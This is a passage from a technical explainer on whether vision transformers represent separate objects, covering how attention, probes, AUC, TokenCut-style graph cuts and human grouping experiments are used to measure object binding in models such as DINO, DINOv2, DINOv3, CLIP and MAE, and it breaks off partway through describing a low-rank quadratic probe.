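# Object-centric representations in vision transformers and how their disentanglement is measured

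## How vision transformers represent an image, and what it means to separate objects

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into small squares and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each square. An object-centric representation keeps the information about each object in a scene separate from the information about its neighbours. Vision transformers have no component for doing this. Yet Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found that the attention maps of one such network followed the outlines of objects, although it was trained without labels. Researchers have since looked for object structure in other parts of these networks, and their answers depend heavily on how they define and measure the separation of objects.

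### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, a network originally developed for translating text, and fed it pieces of images instead of words.

A vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels splits a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of two zebras into a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length called the patch token (also 768 in the common "Base" size). The token doesn't encode where its patch was in the image, so the network adds a learned vector for each grid position, called the position embedding. Position embeddings start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout of the image, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby positions had similar embeddings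 after training.

Another token, [CLS] (short for "class"), goes in front of the 196. It starts as the same learned vector for every image, and by the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole image.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer has an attention step and a step in which a small network, the MLP, processes every token separately. Writing $z$ for the tokens and LN for a normalisation that rescales each vector, one layer computes

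$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')).$$

Both steps add something to the existing vector. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, stresses that a layer updates a token rather than replacing it. Researchers call each token's running vector its residual stream. Every patch has its own stream from the first layer to the last, and *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) points out that information passes between streams only through attention. For example, the token for a patch on a zebra's ear needs attention to get information from a patch on the zebra's leg.

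An attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. For a token with normalised vector $h_i$, a head computes a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i.$$

The query stands for what the token looks for, the key for what it offers for matching, and the value for what it passes on. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

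$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose there are only three tokens to read from: a leg of the same zebra, a leg of the other zebra, and some grass. The ear's query has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with their keys, and $d = 4$. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 1 and 0, and the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ear token therefore receives mostly the value of its own zebra's leg. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ stay fixed after training, but the weights $A_{ij}$ are new for every image.

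In large models, however, some patch tokens stop describing their patch. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2 percent of the output tokens in a large DINOv2 model had roughly ten times the norm of the rest, and that these outliers appeared mostly on uniform background. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from an ordinary token 41.7 percent of the time, but from an outlier only 22.8 percent of the time. On a benchmark of aircraft types, a classifier reached 79.1 percent accuracy from one outlier token and 17.1 percent from one ordinary token. The network had apparently used the tokens of dispensable patches to store information about the whole image.

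Darcet and colleagues added register tokens, extra learned inputs with no image position, to hold the information that the model had been storing in outlier tokens, and the outliers disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to mimic registers without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the outliers. The number of outliers in a model depends partly on how they are defined. Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff by hand for DINOv2, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 percent of tokens with the longest vectors in each model, so it finds outliers in every model.

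None of these tokens stands for an object. A patch token corresponds to a square of the image, which may cover an ear, or an ear and some grass. The [CLS] token corresponds to the entire image, and a register to no particular place. Slot models reserve a vector for each object, but a plain vision transformer has no token for a region larger than a patch and smaller than the whole image. Li, Salehi and colleagues conclude in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) that any grouping of features into objects must therefore arise in relations between tokens.

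### How the models learn

How much object structure a vision transformer ends up with varies with its training.

DINO, introduced by Caron and colleagues, trains without labels. Two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the [CLS] token. Some of the student's crops are small while the teacher's are all large, so the student has to infer the whole from a part. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

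Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, kept this objective and added one for patches. They masked some of the student's patches and trained the student to match the teacher's output at those positions. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 142 million automatically selected images, then trained smaller models to imitate it.

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the model to 6.7 billion parameters. As training went on, image classification kept improving, but more and more patch tokens came to resemble those of unrelated patches. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, penalises the network when the similarities between all pairs of patches drift from those of an earlier checkpoint, while leaving the patch vectors themselves free to change.

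To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs and trained an image network and a text network on them together. Training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in missing parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75 percent of each image's patches at random, ran the network on the rest, and had a second, smaller network reconstruct the missing pixels. They discarded the smaller network after training.

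Supervised models learn from human labels. A classifier on top of the [CLS] token is trained to predict the image's category, usually one of the 1,000 in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

None of these methods provides object outlines, though a caption may mention that an image contains two zebras. Li and colleagues still found a clear signal in DINOv2, CLIP and supervised models of which patches belong to the same object, but only a weak one in MAE.

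### The binding problem

A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same features (red, blue, square, circle) as one with a red circle and a blue square. To tell the scenes apart, a system has to represent which colour goes with which shape. This is called the binding problem. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it in neural networks back to Frank Rosenblatt in 1961. People also make binding errors when they have little time to look. In an experiment by Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt, viewers who saw coloured shapes for a fifth of a second sometimes reported the colour of one with the shape of another.

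Greff and colleagues divide the problem into segregation (forming objects from raw input), representation (keeping their information separate) and composition (using the objects in reasoning). Research on vision transformers on their own mostly concerns segregation and representation. Composition becomes relevant when a language model has to answer questions about the picture, and *Lost in the Slots* (Dev, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) tests it this way.

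Greff and colleagues argue that ordinary networks fail at binding because their architecture and weights, which are fixed after training, largely determine where information flows. Li and colleagues reply that a network might still learn binding despite the limits of its architecture. Attention weights change with the image, so a network that encodes which patches belong together could use that information to direct attention. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question.

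Colour and shape do little to distinguish two zebras in an image. The zebras also share a category, so a network could label every relevant patch "zebra" without representing that there are two animals. *Objects as Addresses* (Sabri and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate category from instance, the individual animal to which a head or leg belongs. For instances that look identical, *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts location as a feature, so that no two objects in a scene share all their features.

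### Three meanings of disentanglement

"Disentanglement" can refer to three different properties of a representation.

Object separation means that different instances have distinguishable representations. In an image of two zebras side by side, a network separates them if its patch tokens can be used to tell the left zebra's patches from the right one's, instead of grouping both animals into a single striped region.

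Binding information is how much a representation reveals about which combinations of features are present as objects. If binding succeeds for the scene with the red square, one can tell from the representation that the scene contains a red square and no red circle. When binding fails, one can recover all four features and still not know which of the two scenes the network received.

Property disentanglement applies within a single object. Greff and colleagues describe it as independent factors, such as colour and shape, corresponding to separate features of the representation. If an experimenter changes the colour part of a red square's representation to blue, colour and shape are disentangled in this sense if a shape classifier still returns "square", but not if it returns "circle".

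A network can have one of these properties and lack another. If it tags every patch with the right object but loses all colour information, it separates objects but cannot distinguish a red square from a blue one. A network with one unit for "red square" and another for "blue circle" has binding information but no separate representation of colour to edit. A summary vector with one unit each for red, blue, square and circle separates the properties cleanly but does not record which colour belongs to which shape, and Greff and colleagues use it to illustrate the binding failure. A high score for property disentanglement is therefore no evidence of binding, and in scenes with several objects the two can conflict.

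### What a measurement can establish

Experiments on any of the three properties can ask four different things, which matter as much as the choice of property.

*Can the information be decoded?* If a classifier recovers "red" from the tokens on the square, the colour is there in some form.

The square's tokens may also contain information about other objects, such as the fact that the circle is blue. This is plausible in a vision transformer because attention mixes tokens at every layer, and the outlier tokens described by Darcet and colleagues hold information about the entire image. We can test for this by trying to decode the circle's colour from the square's tokens. Failure suggests that the square's tokens are free of that information.

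One test of separation is to edit part of a representation and check that only the intended thing changes. Sabri and colleagues edited the part of a query that directs where an attention head reads. In DINOv2 and most of the other models they tested, the head then read from a region belonging to a different individual.

A network can contain information that no later layer uses. To test whether the model uses binding information, Li and colleagues took the part of each token that their probe identified as binding information and shuffled it between patches. Segmentation accuracy fell and the DINO training loss rose, which suggests that the model does use it. However, the test assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding information from everything else in the token. If it does not, shuffling may also damage other information. Li and colleagues write that they have not established a causal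 link between binding and performance on later tasks.

### Probes, controls and AUC

Most evidence that information can be decoded comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the vectors of a frozen network. They run labelled images through the network, store the tokens at some layer, fit the probe on part of the data and test it on the rest. The simplest kind is linear and takes a token $x$ and returns the probability $\sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The position test on outlier tokens used a linear model of this sort. For objects, the input is often a pair of patch tokens and the label is whether both lie on the same instance.

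A strong probe may learn the task itself. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information needed to find the zebras, so a large enough network trained on pixels with zebra outlines as labels will find them, but this doesn't mean that the pixels "represent" zebras. A deep probe on top of a vision transformer might likewise learn to find the zebras itself, and researchers could wrongly attribute that ability to the layer underneath.

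One safeguard is to keep the probe simple, so that it can only pick up information already in a convenient form. Another is to train the same probe on arbitrary control labels that the network would not be expected to encode. If the probe learns these about as well as the real labels, its accuracy reflects its own capacity. Researchers can also probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Such a network will often score above chance, because random weights still pass on colour and position, so only the trained network's margin over it is due to training. Comparing training methods is another check. The weak result for MAE, from the same kind of probe on the same type of architecture, makes it hard to argue that the probe alone produced the strong result for DINOv2.

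A simple probe can, however, miss information that is present and so underestimate how much a representation contains. Huang and colleagues want to measure the total binding information, so they compare linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes. A simple probe is better for testing whether information is easy to read, while a strong one is better for testing whether it is there at all. Two papers can therefore disagree about the same layer because they measured different things.

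Accuracy is also a poor score when one answer is much more common than the other. Most pairs of patches lie on different objects, and in the data of Li and colleagues a probe that always answers "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. Many studies report AUC instead, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair (same object) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative pair (different objects), with ties counting half:

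$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\Big).$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative pairs, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose three positive pairs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three negative pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The 0.9 is higher than all three negative scores, and the 0.6 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The positive pair therefore scores higher in 7 of 9 comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1. A probe that gives every pair the same score gets 0.5, which is chance level, however rare positive pairs are.

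A binding probe may score well by relying on shortcuts such as texture or distance. *I Walk the Line* (2026) compares probes on intact and scrambled objects to measure how much the score depends on the object being intact. Distance can be a shortcut because neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object. Using distance alone, without a network, Sabri and colleagues got an AUC of 0.79 on pairs of patches from objects of one category. They then balanced the pairs so that every offset between patches, in distance and direction, occurred equally often within one animal and across two, and the AUC from distance fell to chance.

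## Finding objects in attention maps and patch similarities without a trained probe

A probe needs labelled objects to train on, and its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than what the network represents. Several methods avoid this by applying a fixed rule to quantities that a frozen network computes anyway, such as attention weights or the similarity of two patch tokens, to produce an object outline. Researchers use labels only to score the outline.

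### Attention from the [CLS] token

Caron and colleagues obtained the earliest of these results from the [CLS] token's attention to each patch in the last layer of DINO. They built a mask by adding patches, starting with the largest attention weight, until the mask held 60 percent of the total weight. If five patches had weights of 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the first two would form the mask.

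Jaccard similarity, also called intersection over union (IoU), measures how well a mask matches the true object by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. On PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs showing objects from 20 categories, masks from the best attention head of a small DINO model scored 45.9 percent. The same architecture scored 27.3 percent after training with labels, only about five points above the 22.0 percent it scored with random weights. DINO's masks are still rough outlines, but its training does not reward good masks.

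*Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60 percent rule at every layer of several models and found that the self-supervised models MAE, MoCo and BEiT produced masks comparable in quality to DINO's. The late layers of supervised models and CLIP did much worse, but their early and middle layers came closer. Averaging the attention maps of the patch tokens worked about as well as using the [CLS] token's map.

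### Whether the maps show what the model uses

People often read a [CLS] attention map as a picture of where the model gets its summary of the image. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this reading on DINOv2 models with registers. In such a model, the last attention step gives the [CLS] token

$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} a_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} a_j v_j,$$

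and a map over the image shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum. In the two smaller of four model sizes, most of the attention went to patches. The "large" and "giant" models, with 300 million and 1.1 billion parameters, paid more attention to the registers.

Attention weights alone don't settle the matter, since a token with a large weight and a short value vector contributes little. Lappe and Giese therefore set the weights on all registers (or all patches) to zero and compared the resulting output with the normal one. Their measure was linear centred kernel alignment,

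$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\text{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\text{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\text{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ hold the two outputs for the same images, one image per row, after subtracting the mean. The matrix $XX^\top$ lists how similar each image is to every other, so CKA is 1 if both outputs arrange the images in the same way. For the two smaller models, the output from patches alone matched the normal output almost perfectly. In the giant model the match broke down, and the output from registers alone came closer. For one image, the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output was −0.0092, which means that the two vectors were practically at right angles. Not every image showed a disconnect this large.

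This disconnect can also occur without registers. In the giant DINOv2 model without registers, the [CLS] token's residual stream already contains nearly the final summary before the last layer, and the patches add only small corrections. An attention map in such a model can outline a dog perfectly and still be a poor guide to how the model formed its summary. Lappe and Giese did not find this disconnect in the base-size model, which many of the studies below use.

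### Splitting a graph of patches

The [CLS] token provides one attention map per head. Comparing all patches with each other uses much more of the network's information and requires no summary token.

Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) introduced LOST in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*. LOST takes the keys from DINO's last layer and links two patches if the dot product of their keys is not negative. The method relies on the assumptions that an object covers less area than the background and that its patches resemble each other more than they resemble the background. The patch with the fewest links should then lie on an object, so LOST uses it as the seed. It then takes the patches with the fewest links, typically 100, and groups the seed with those linked to it. Finally, it keeps every patch in the image whose total similarity to this group is non-negative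 and draws a box around the connected region that contains the seed.

TokenCut, from Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, also builds a graph from DINO's keys but divides the whole graph at once. Let $E_{ij}$ be the strength of the link between patches $i$ and $j$. For a division of all patches $V$ into two groups $A$ and $B$, the normalised cut is

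$$\text{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)},$$

where $C(A,B)$ adds up the links between the groups and $C(A,V)$ adds up the links from patches in $A$ to all patches. A good division cuts few strong links compared with the total on each side.

Take four patches: $a$ and $b$ on a zebra, $c$ and $d$ on grass. Links within each pair have strength 0.9, links across pairs have strength 0.1, and no patch has a link to itself. Every patch then has links worth 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. Separating the zebra from the grass cuts four links of 0.1, so

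$$\text{Ncut}(\{a,b\},\{c,d\}) = \frac{0.4}{2.2} + \frac{0.4}{2.2} \approx 0.36.$$

Putting one zebra patch with one grass patch cuts both strong links and two weak ones:

$$\text{Ncut}(\{a,c\},\{b,d\}) = \frac{2.0}{2.2} + \frac{2.0}{2.2} \approx 1.82.$$

Splitting off $a$ alone gives 1.1/1.1 + 1.1/3.3 ≈ 1.33. A group of one patch loses all of its links, so dividing by the group's total always makes its term 1, however weak the links are. Without this division, an algorithm could often get the smallest cut by splitting off a single unusual patch.

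An image with 196 patches has far too many possible divisions to try. TokenCut instead solves the equation

$$(D - E)\,y = \lambda D y,$$

in which $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each patch's total link strength. The smallest solution, $\lambda = 0$, gives every patch the same number and is useless for dividing them. The next smallest gives the best division if patches may take any real value instead of belonging strictly to one group. For the four patches it is $y = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ with $\lambda \approx 0.36$, the cost of the right split. TokenCut puts patches above the average of $y$ in one group and the rest in the other.

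TokenCut then selects the group containing the largest absolute value in $y$ as the object. This relies on the same assumption as LOST, that object patches have fewer links, which tends to give them larger absolute values in $y$. (In the toy example the groups tie.) The box goes around the largest connected region in that group. TokenCut also simplifies the graph beforehand by setting a link's strength to 1 if the cosine similarity is at least 0.2 and to 0.00001 otherwise. Moving this cutoff between 0 and 0.3 changed the results by less than three points.

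Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues developed a similar approach at about the same time in *Deep Spectral Methods* (2022). They used several eigenvectors of the graph to divide an image into more than two segments. According to *TokenCut* (2022), a later version of Wang and colleagues' paper, their graph keeps graded link strengths and also takes colour into account.

The usual score for these methods is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the box of at least one labelled object. With the same small DINO model, boxes from [CLS] attention scored 45.8 on VOC 2007, while LOST and TokenCut, which compare patch features, scored 61.9 and 68.8. The patch tokens therefore held considerably more information about the object's extent than the [CLS] attention map showed.

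### Why the method fails on newer models

TokenCut has not clearly improved with DINOv2 and DINOv3, even though their patch tokens are better than DINO's for most purposes. In the DINOv3 paper, Siméoni and colleagues reported that DINOv2 fails at object discovery, which they attributed partly to artifacts in its patch tokens. Their largest model scored 66.1 on VOC 2007 when they used its output tokens instead of the keys. Two papers from 2026 report poor results for both DINOv2 and DINOv3 and give different explanations.

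Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, think that researchers have been looking in too few places. The [CLS] token has to summarise the whole image, including texture and context, so its attention spills onto regions outside the object. TokenCut avoids the [CLS] token but uses only keys, and only from the last layer. Their method, Object-DINO, compares patches by query, key and value in every head of every layer. For head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and with $r$ standing for the queries, keys or values scaled to length 1, it computes

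$$A_r^{\ell,h} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r\,r^\top}{\tau}\right), \qquad A_{\text{ens}}^{\ell,h} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_q^{\ell,h} + A_k^{\ell,h} + A_v^{\ell,h}\right).$$

Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that sum to 1, as in ordinary attention. Rawlekar and colleagues set $\tau$ to 60. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with this value the largest weight in a row can exceed the smallest by only about 3 percent, and the softmax does little more than rescale the similarities.

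A model with 12 layers of 12 heads yields 144 such maps per image. Object-DINO sorts them into five clusters and picks the one with the most heads from the last layer, because earlier work found the clearest objects in that layer. It then runs TokenCut on the combined maps of the chosen heads. Across 4,000 photographs, the chosen cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10 and left out four of the 12 heads in the last layer.

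On VOC 2007, DINOv3's CorLoc rose from 26.0 to 27.5 with the selected heads of the last layer and to 30.8 with the selected heads of all layers. This supports the claim that earlier layers contain useful information. The paper's finding that object-centric heads are most common in the last layer is weaker evidence, because the rule for choosing the cluster favours that result from the start. Rawlekar and colleagues also gave their maps to language models that describe images. For one of these, LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions mentioning an absent object fell from 26.2 to 18.4 percent, which equals the best earlier method's result.

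Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, found a different cause by giving the models images of white noise. Noise has no spatial structure, so any smooth pattern across the patches must come from the model. They took the last-layer keys for a noise image, found the directions along which the keys varied most, and checked whether neighbouring patches had similar values along each direction. Values along the leading directions formed strong patterns in DINOv2 and DINOv3, such as smooth waves across the image, but only a faint pattern in DINO. The effect is named after pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in things like clouds.

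These directions also dominate the keys of ordinary photographs. In the base-size DINOv3, 2 percent of the directions account for 65 percent of the variance, so cosine similarity depends mostly on the model's fixed pattern and only a little on the objects. Lappe and Giese found a related problem with register tokens. A few extreme dimensions gave these tokens a cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different images, although other dimensions varied with the image.

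Lin and colleagues tested their explanation by weakening the pattern in one model and adding it to another. When they reduced the variance along the pattern's directions to the typical level of the other directions, DINOv3's score on VOC 2007 rose from 42.5 to 68.1. Shrinking the same number of random directions did not improve the score. When they added DINOv3's pattern to the keys of the original DINO, that model's score fell to DINOv3's level. A version of the pattern with shuffled positions lowered the score just as much, so the drop depends on the pattern's share of the variance rather than its shape.

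They traced the effect to training. Both newer models learn to predict the content of masked patches, while DINO's objective applies only to the [CLS] token. In pairs of small models that differed only in this patch objective, the model trained with it kept a strong pattern up to the last layer and found fewer objects.

The table gives CorLoc for the methods discussed so far. The DINO rows are for a small model, and the rows from Lin and colleagues are for base-size models.

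| Model and method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, [CLS] attention | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| DINO, LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| DINO, TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |
| DINOv2, TokenCut (Rawlekar and colleagues) | 16.2 | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, Object-DINO | 25.7 | 30.7 | 19.7 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut (Rawlekar and colleagues) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| DINOv3, Object-DINO | 30.8 | 36.0 | 23.4 |
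| DINOv2, TokenCut (Lin and colleagues) | 47.7 | 53.8 | 40.4 |
| DINOv2, pattern removed | 65.4 | 69.7 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3, TokenCut (Lin and colleagues) | 42.5 | 47.5 | 27.0 |
| DINOv3, pattern removed | 68.1 | 73.4 | 58.7 |

The two papers report very different scores for plain TokenCut. Rawlekar and colleagues' improved scores are lower than Lin and colleagues' scores before any improvement, so the set-ups must differ, possibly in image resolution. This makes it hard to say how much Object-DINO would add to a stronger baseline. Lin and colleagues' explanation seems better supported because it holds under interventions in both directions, and shrinking the pattern closes most of the gap between the newer models and DINO.

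Supervised models, by contrast, have been weak at locating objects from the start. *Spec²R* (2026), a method for recovering this ability in models trained on labels, raised one model's CorLoc on VOC 2007 by almost 30 points, but none of the supervised models it was tested on overtook DINO.

### Comparison with human grouping

A box score depends on the rule for choosing one object per image. Researchers can instead start from a given point and measure whether the patches most similar to it lie on the same object. They can ask people much the same question.

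For *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues showed 72 students photographs with two dots and asked whether the dots were on the same object. Their model of this task spreads attention from the central dot, at each step adding adjacent patches that are similar enough to the region reached so far. The number of steps needed to reach the other dot predicts the reaction time. The best version used queries from DINOv2 and had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human reaction times, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 for two convolutional networks (an older architecture that processes images with local filters). Unlike people, the model also took longer when the dots were farther apart on different objects.

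Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, compared more recent models on what appears to be the same human data. Students judged whether two dots were on the same object. One dot was always in the centre of the image, on an object that overlapped with another. The second was about 3 or 6 degrees of visual angle away, on the same object or a different one. Both distances were used in both cases, so students couldn't work out the answer from distance alone. Each of the 255 images had all four versions, but each student saw only one version of an image. The students had to keep their eyes on the central dot and answer as fast as they could without losing accuracy. They were right 90 percent of the time, and fastest when the dots were close together on one object.

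The researchers made three measurements on nine models. For the first, they trained a probe, a small two-layer network, on about 30,000 other dot pairs. It used the two patch tokens to classify each pair as "same" or "different". Half the test pairs were "same", so chance is 50 percent. They trained a similar network to predict the average human reaction time for each pair.

The remaining measurement needs no training. It takes the cosine similarity between the patch under the central dot and every other patch, and computes the AUC for using these similarities to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it. DINOv3 had the highest AUC, closely followed by DINOv2, while the supervised models did worse. Across the nine models, the AUC had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how well the model predicted reaction times, or 0.92 when a linear predictor replaced the two-layer network. The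 ordering is clear, although nine models is a small sample and several are closely related.

| Model | Same/different accuracy (%) | Reaction-time correlation, relative to agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| Convolutional, trained to imitate DINOv3 | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| MAE | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| DINO | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer, ImageNet-21K | 72.2 | 0.59 |
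| Supervised transformer, ImageNet-1K | 70.6 | 0.59 |
| Supervised convolutional, ImageNet-21K | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| Supervised convolutional, ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 0.47 |

The last column divides each model's correlation by 0.42, the correlation between the average reaction times of two random halves of the students. This overstates how closely the models match people, because a model that predicted the true averages perfectly would correlate with either noisy half at roughly $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$. DINOv3's raw correlation was 0.35. Still, it predicted reaction times within each of the four conditions (correlations of 0.32 to 0.43), so its predictions reflected more than the general advantage of "same" pairs.

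Adeli and colleagues tested whether patch similarities cause the match with human behavior by retraining the last layer of the four supervised models to reproduce DINOv3's similarities between all pairs of patches. Accuracy on the dot task rose by about 8 to 18 points. The relative correlation with reaction times rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for one transformer and 0.70 for the other. Training the models to reproduce DINOv3's [CLS] token instead brought no improvement.

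These results seem to contradict the failure of DINOv2 and DINOv3 at TokenCut. The choice of vector doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the 2023 study used keys too and found an AUC of 0.87 for DINOv2 and 0.80 for DINO. A likelier reason is that the tasks differ. TokenCut divides the whole image once, and a strong fixed pattern can determine that division. The AUC starts from a patch on a known object and, unlike the dot pairs, doesn't control for distance. A smooth pattern may even raise the AUC, since it makes nearby patches alike and nearby patches tend to share an object.

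Adeli and colleagues found similar AUCs for all 12 attention heads in DINOv3's last layer, but Rawlekar and colleagues excluded four heads in that layer because they missed parts of objects or included background. Both findings may hold, because heads that outline objects differently can still rank patches about equally well.

### Two objects of the same kind

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that TokenCut assumes a single salient object and misses one of two overlapping objects. Rawlekar and colleagues say that Object-DINO only separates foreground from background. Neither method was designed to separate two objects of the same kind, such as two zebras, and failing to do so would barely lower their scores.

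Suppose patches on the same zebra have a similarity of 0.9, patches on different zebras 0.6, and zebra and grass patches 0.1. TokenCut's cutoff of 0.2 turns both 0.9 and 0.6 into links of strength 1, so links between the zebras are as strong as links within each one, and the best cut runs between zebras and grass. The result can still count as correct under CorLoc, which requires an IoU above 0.5 with a labeled object. If the zebras stand side by side and the larger one's box fills 60 percent of the box around both, the IoU with the larger zebra is 0.6.

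The AUC from a single patch can also be nearly perfect for a model that represents only "zebra" and "not zebra". Suppose the model separates two zebras from grass perfectly but gives both zebras exactly the same similarity to a starting patch on the first. If the second zebra makes up a tenth of the patches outside the first, the AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

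## Decoding whether two patches belong to the same object

Cosine similarity compares two patch tokens across all of their thousand or so directions. If only a few of those directions distinguish one zebra from another, the score will mostly reflect the stripes and other features the animals share. A trained probe can pick out those few directions. Li and colleagues built a probe that takes two patch tokens from a frozen vision transformer and returns the probability that both patches lie on the same instance. They call this property IsSameObject, and several later studies reuse their probe.

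### Training data and pairs

Li and colleagues used ADE20K, a set of photographs of everyday scenes with the objects outlined and named. DINOv2 divides each image into 1,369 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which form about 936,000 pairs. Li and colleagues drew only 64 patches at random from each image and used the 2,016 pairs among them to train a separate probe for each layer. The loss was binary cross-entropy, which grows as the probe assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

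Sampling patch pairs at random favours large objects. An object that covers half of the image contains both patches in about a quarter of all pairs (0.5 × 0.5), while one that covers a tenth contains both in only about 1 percent. A high score on such pairs therefore reflects performance on large objects, such as sofas and buildings, more than on small ones, such as cups.

### Why the probe multiplies tokens

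The simplest probe in the study is linear. For two tokens $x$ and $y$ it computes

$$\sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b),$$

which amounts to giving each patch a score of its own and adding the two scores.

Addition is the wrong operation for decoding whether two patches belong to the same object. For example, a network could mark instances with a single number, +1 on every patch of the left zebra and −1 on every patch of the right one.

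| Pair | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the left zebra (+1, +1) | 2 | 1 |
| Both on the right zebra (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 |
| One on each (+1, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The linear probe would have to score same-object pairs, whose sums are 2 and −2, above different-object pairs, whose sum is 0. No choice of $w$ does that, because a score that rises with the sum ranks the right zebra's pairs lowest, and a score that falls with the sum ranks the left zebra's pairs lowest. If both zebras contribute the same number of pairs, the AUC is 0.5, even though the code identifies the instance perfectly. The product of the two patches' codes separates the pairs without error. A linear probe can learn only which patches tend to occur in same-object pairs, such as patches on large objects.

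The diagonal quadratic probe multiplies the tokens dimension by dimension and learns one weight for each of the $d$ products:

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{d} w_m x_m y_m + b\Big).$$

It works if the instance code sits in particular dimensions of the token, but not if the code is mixed with other information. Take tokens with two dimensions that store an instance code $c$ and a texture $t$ as $(c+t,\; c-t)$. For a second token with code $c'$ and texture $t'$, the weighted products add up to

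$$(w_1+w_2)(cc' + tt') + (w_1-w_2)(ct' + tc').$$

The useful term $cc'$ always has the same weight as the texture term $tt'$, so the probe cannot use one without the other. Adding the two dimensions of each token before multiplying removes the texture term, leaving $2c \times 2c' = 4cc'$.

The low-rank quadratic probe can do this. Its formula is

$$\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b), \qquad W_2 = S W_1,$$

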